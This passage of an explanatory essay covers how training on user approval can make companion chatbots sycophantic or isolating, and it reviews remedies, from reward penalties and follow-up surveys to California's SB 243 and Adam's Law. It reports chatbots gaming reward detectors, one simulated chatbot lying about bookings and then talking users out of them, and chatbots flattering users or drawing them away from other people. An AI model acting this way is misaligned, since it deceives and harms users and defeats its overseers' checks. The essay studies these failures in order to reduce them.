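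The accounts differ on people who are content alone. A retired translator might see his brother twice a year, spend most evenings discussing Greek poetry with an AI and say that he is happy. Only the view that friendship is good for people whether or not they want it implies that he is missing out. Even someone who holds that view should doubt that nagging would help, because telling him he ought to want a friend doesn't give him one.

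The assistant has some reason to find out whether a solitary widower is content or has given up. He may have stopped seeing people when his wife died and never started again. If he brings up his solitude, the assistant could ask whether he misses having company, and then accept his answer.

The two companies' rules could lead to different conclusions about him. Anthropic asks whether he would endorse his reliance on the AI if he thought about it, and he probably would. OpenAI's rule protects his desire for human company as well as his capacity for it. If years of easy evenings with the AI have made him stop looking forward to seeing people, that counts against the AI under OpenAI's rule, even if he is glad not to miss them.

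## Changing what is rewarded, in training, products and law

Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules affect what a chatbot tells a solitary widower only if training rewards replies that follow those rules. If training also rewards whatever users enjoy, the chatbot may learn to break the rules when doing so pleases the user.

### Cancelling the advantage of isolating replies

Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when RLHF makes a behaviour more common, used the same mathematics to design a remedy. They looked for the model closest to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, on the condition that it agrees with users' mistakes no more often than the starting model did. They proved that exactly one model fits this description. Developers can get it by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward for every reply that agrees with a mistake:

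λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and M₀ is the same average over its other replies. If the formula gives a negative number, training would not have increased agreement, so the penalty is zero.

A developer could penalise isolating replies in the same way. In the earlier example, 10% of the replies to a woman whose boyfriend forgot her birthday were isolating, and these scored 1.0 while the others scored 0.5. With β at 2, the penalty is:

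λ = ½ × ln(e² / e¹) = 0.5

This cancels the isolating replies' lead, so their share stays at 10% instead of rising to 23%. The developer would have to subtract more to push the share below 10%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every message would take a lot of computation and might not work on new messages, so Shapira's team also describe a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. An average could hide the people most at risk from isolating replies. Suppose that raters score isolating replies the same as others in 98% of conversations, but two points higher in the other 2%. With β at 2, ordinary training would raise the share of isolating replies in that 2% of conversations from 10% to 86%. A penalty of about 0.09 applied everywhere would bring the average across all conversations back to 10%, but the share in that 2% would still be 84%. A developer using a single penalty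 would need to check small groups of users separately.

Any such penalty needs a detector to identify the replies to penalise. For agreement, this could be another AI acting as judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a probe of the chatbot's internal activations. Shapira and his co-authors have not trained a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar agreement score when picking the best of several replies, and sycophancy fell.

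A detector for replies that isolate the user would be harder to build. The penalty on agreement applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know the facts as well as the content of the reply. Similarly, a penalty on isolating replies should apply only when there is no good reason to draw the user away from someone. If it also applied when a chatbot told a woman that her partner's violence was abuse, the chatbot would learn to keep quiet about abuse. The detector would also have to detect omissions, such as when a chatbot comforts a user for an hour without mentioning the user's sister. Developers could train a detector on conversations labelled by counsellors, but OpenAI's experts often disagreed about which replies were desirable.

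A chatbot can also learn to write whatever the detector misses. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, one switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them. Developers could guard against this by having people read a sample of conversations and keeping their judgements out of training, so the chatbot can't learn to satisfy them.

### Grading by written principles

If people prefer flattery, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward flattery. Shapira's team see this as a reason to use feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by other models. For example, a grader model might pick whichever of two replies better follows the principle that a chatbot shouldn't condemn someone after hearing only one side.

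This kind of grading is cheap because it requires no new ratings from people, and companies already use it alongside ratings. To decide which replies to reward, Anthropic uses feedback from people, data generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, and advice from in-house experts on sensitive conversations. The most relevant test so far is Anthropic's training on relationship questions, which may have helped make Claude less sycophantic.

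A chatbot can game written principles by only appearing to follow them. If the grader rewards any encouragement to see other people, the chatbot can end every reply with "Have you talked to a friend about this?" The grader is also usually a language model that has learned from people's ratings, so it may share the faults it is supposed to correct. And when the principles are wrong, the company's mistake reaches every user at once, whereas ratings at least give users a way to object.

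### Asking people weeks later

In their position paper, Anderson and colleagues propose training their opt-in wellbeing mode partly on how users fare later, while keeping ordinary approval training as the default for tasks such as coding. Days or weeks after a conversation, the company would ask consenting users how things had turned out, for example whether they regretted a decision. It would first use the answers to test the model, and would train on them only after researchers had shown that the answers measured something worthwhile.

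Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from accepting that the person probably isn't interested, but no single reply is bad enough for the user to give it a thumbs down.

A rating given a month later doesn't show which of several hundred replies made the difference. The paper describes several ways round this. Developers could score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's point of view. This is the cheapest option, but researchers would have to check that the scores predict how people's lives go. Developers could instead train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out, and reward each reply for the change in the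 prediction. If one reply raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 40% to 55%, and the next lowers it to 50%, they earn +15 and −5 points. The points add up to the overall change, so in principle dragging the conversation out earns the chatbot nothing extra. Developers could also compare whole conversations by their eventual outcomes. This avoids much of the guesswork, but it is the most expensive option because they would have to collect enough outcomes to compare.

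A chatbot could game all of these. It could ask about the boyfriend's point of view in a way that invites contempt for him, or find replies that the prediction model overrates. Later ratings have a deeper problem, because a man may not regret losing his friendships if a chatbot has gradually talked him out of them.

A company could ask users about their lives as well as their feelings, for example how many friends they saw last week. But if it rewarded the chatbot based on the answers, the chatbot might learn to nag people into going out, urge someone to return to a cruel family, or even influence what people reported. It would be safer to use the answers to choose between versions of a chatbot than to reward individual replies.

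This would also be affordable. Suppose a company randomly gives users one of two versions and wants a good (80%) chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. The number of answers it needs for each version is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

If one user in ten answered, the company would have to ask about 16,000 users of each version, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The result wouldn't show which replies caused the harm, and the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. A company could still use it to avoid releasing a version that made people lonelier.

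Anderson's team accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and sensitive. Telling a company how your marriage is going reveals far more than giving a thumbs up, so they want the questions to be few and voluntary. They point out that companies already train on stand-ins such as engagement, and that this training can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

The wellbeing mode is voluntary, and a man who likes his chatbot because it always agrees with him has little reason to switch on a version that will argue. The follow-up surveys would therefore be most useful if companies also offered them to people who use the default mode. Anderson and colleagues have proposed the wellbeing mode but have not built or tested it.

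According to the position paper, a model trained for approval will keep undermining safeguards added to the product, so adding them without changing training, as some people suggest, won't be enough. A reminder to take a break, for example, won't achieve much if the chatbot's next message hints that it has something important to say.

### Limits on time, memory and persona

Break reminders interfere least with what people want to do, but they may reach few users. California's three-hour interval for minors is much longer than most people's daily use, even on Character.AI. Its reminders would therefore mainly reach a small group of very heavy users, who may also find them easiest to ignore.

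Companies have tried stricter limits. In 2025, Character.AI restricted under-18s to two hours of conversation a day, then ended their access to open-ended chat. Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their conversations. Many users objected because they liked to reread old conversations and pick them up again.

Limiting a chatbot's memory should make it harder for the chatbot to seem like someone who has known the user for years. But it also prevents some uses that could support the user's other relationships. A chatbot that can't remember that a user was nervous about visiting her sister can't ask how the visit went. A company could let the chatbot remember practical facts about people in the user's life without letting it claim a special understanding of the user, though users might find the distinction hard to see.

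The evidence for limiting a chatbot's persona is better. In the steering-vector trial, people who talked to colder versions became less attached, and the researchers detected no harm to their psychosocial health. Companies could therefore probably make a general assistant less effusive without making its users lonelier, at least over a month.

The best evidence is for features that bring people together, although it comes from outside companion apps. In the UBC trial, texting another student eased loneliness, but texting a chatbot didn't. An app could introduce users who wanted to meet, perhaps starting with people at the same university. The company would have to check identities, deal with harassment and keep adults away from children, all of which costs money. It might also lose subscribers who made friends.

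### When a companion changes or disappears

A new limit can hurt people who are already attached to a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or closed an AI companion. For example, Replika removed erotic role play without warning, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend. Companies made half of the changes at least partly for safety or to comply with laws or other companies' rules.

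For 19 of the cases, the researchers compared Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change with those from the two weeks after it. They used software to look for signs of distress in the wording of 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the apps. To allow for other events, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

After a typical change, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it contained suicidal expression rose by about 11.5%. If 2 in every 100 posts had contained suicidal expression before the change, about 2.2 would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

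The type of change mattered more. Some changes removed something people relied on to keep the relationship going, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. These raised the odds of suicidal expression by an extra 46% compared with changes that left the relationship intact (95% interval 10% to 91%). When a company gave users no practical help, such as a way to save their conversations or keep using an old model for a while, the odds of loneliness rose by an extra 49% (7% to 108%). Some of these differences, including the one in loneliness, shrank over the following two weeks.

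The study measured posts, so it can't show how many people became suicidal. Upset users may be more likely than contented ones to post after a change, and software that counts phrases may misinterpret a post saying that a companion has died. Do and colleagues also left out most changes that nobody had publicly complained about, which probably makes the average change look more harmful than it is. Only eight of the 30 cases involved any practical help, so the estimate of how much that help matters is based on very few examples.

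Companies can still reduce the risk cheaply. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end than when it stopped suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when it turned to business customers. The maker of Moxie, a robot for young children, released software meant to keep the robot working after the company ran out of money.

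The study also suggests that companies should limit attachment early. New users lose nothing if the company never offers them a chatbot that declares its love. For existing users, a company could phase in the limit and help them save what they value. If the chatbot is encouraging people to harm themselves, the company should act immediately, but it should expect some users to need support.

### Notices and crisis protocols

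California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes like customer service or productivity, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

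The law does not address isolation, dependence, or training a chatbot to keep people talking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an earlier draft that would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. A digest of the bill on CalMatters shows that lawmakers dropped this clause. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure and called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. However, the clause would have been difficult to apply, because a chatbot also encourages people to return by giving good answers.

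New York passed its own AI companion law in 2025, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists among the first of its kind. As enacted, it requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users of any age that they aren't talking to a human at least every three hours during a long conversation. Like SB 243, it leaves companies free to reward a chatbot for keeping people talking.

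People can be deeply attached to an AI without believing it has a mind, so they may learn nothing new from a notice that it isn't human.

### Laws that limit use or dependence

California went much further to protect children in September 2026, when it enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a bill to keep children off companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

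| Rules for children | SB 243 | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Break reminder every three hours | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Memory of earlier conversations | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 |
| Push notifications | No rule | Off by default |
| Emotional reliance | No rule | Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot encouraging it |
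| Outside checks | Annual report on crisis referrals | Independent audit every two years, with the first due by 2029 |

Only a parent can change the defaults. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively or simulating romantic interest. The chatbot mustn't discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. The Raine family accuses ChatGPT of doing something close to this. These rules apply to what the chatbot writes, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

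Adam's Law also weakens the incentive to maximise children's use, because a company gains little by making a chatbot more compelling if the child has to stop after two hours. The law bars companies from using what a child tells the chatbot to target advertising, and from using a child's personal information for anything beyond a few purposes, such as providing the service and keeping users safe. Courts could read this as barring companies from training on children's conversations to increase engagement. But the law doesn't mention approval ratings, and a chatbot could still tell a 15-year-old that her best friend is selfish without clearly breaking it.

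Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors without setting a separate date for the deletion. On California's usual timetable, those rules would lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new ones begin, which may leave a gap in protection.

Adults get few of these protections, unless a company chooses to apply the children's rules to everyone instead of determining users' ages. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services. The draft would forbid companies from designing a service with the goal of replacing social interaction or making users dependent, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. This addresses isolation more directly than California's laws do. But training can reward isolating replies without anyone having that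 goal, so a regulator would also need to measure how a service affects its users.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. Their answers could reveal which signals they use to train their models, but this kind of inquiry can't by itself make them change those signals.
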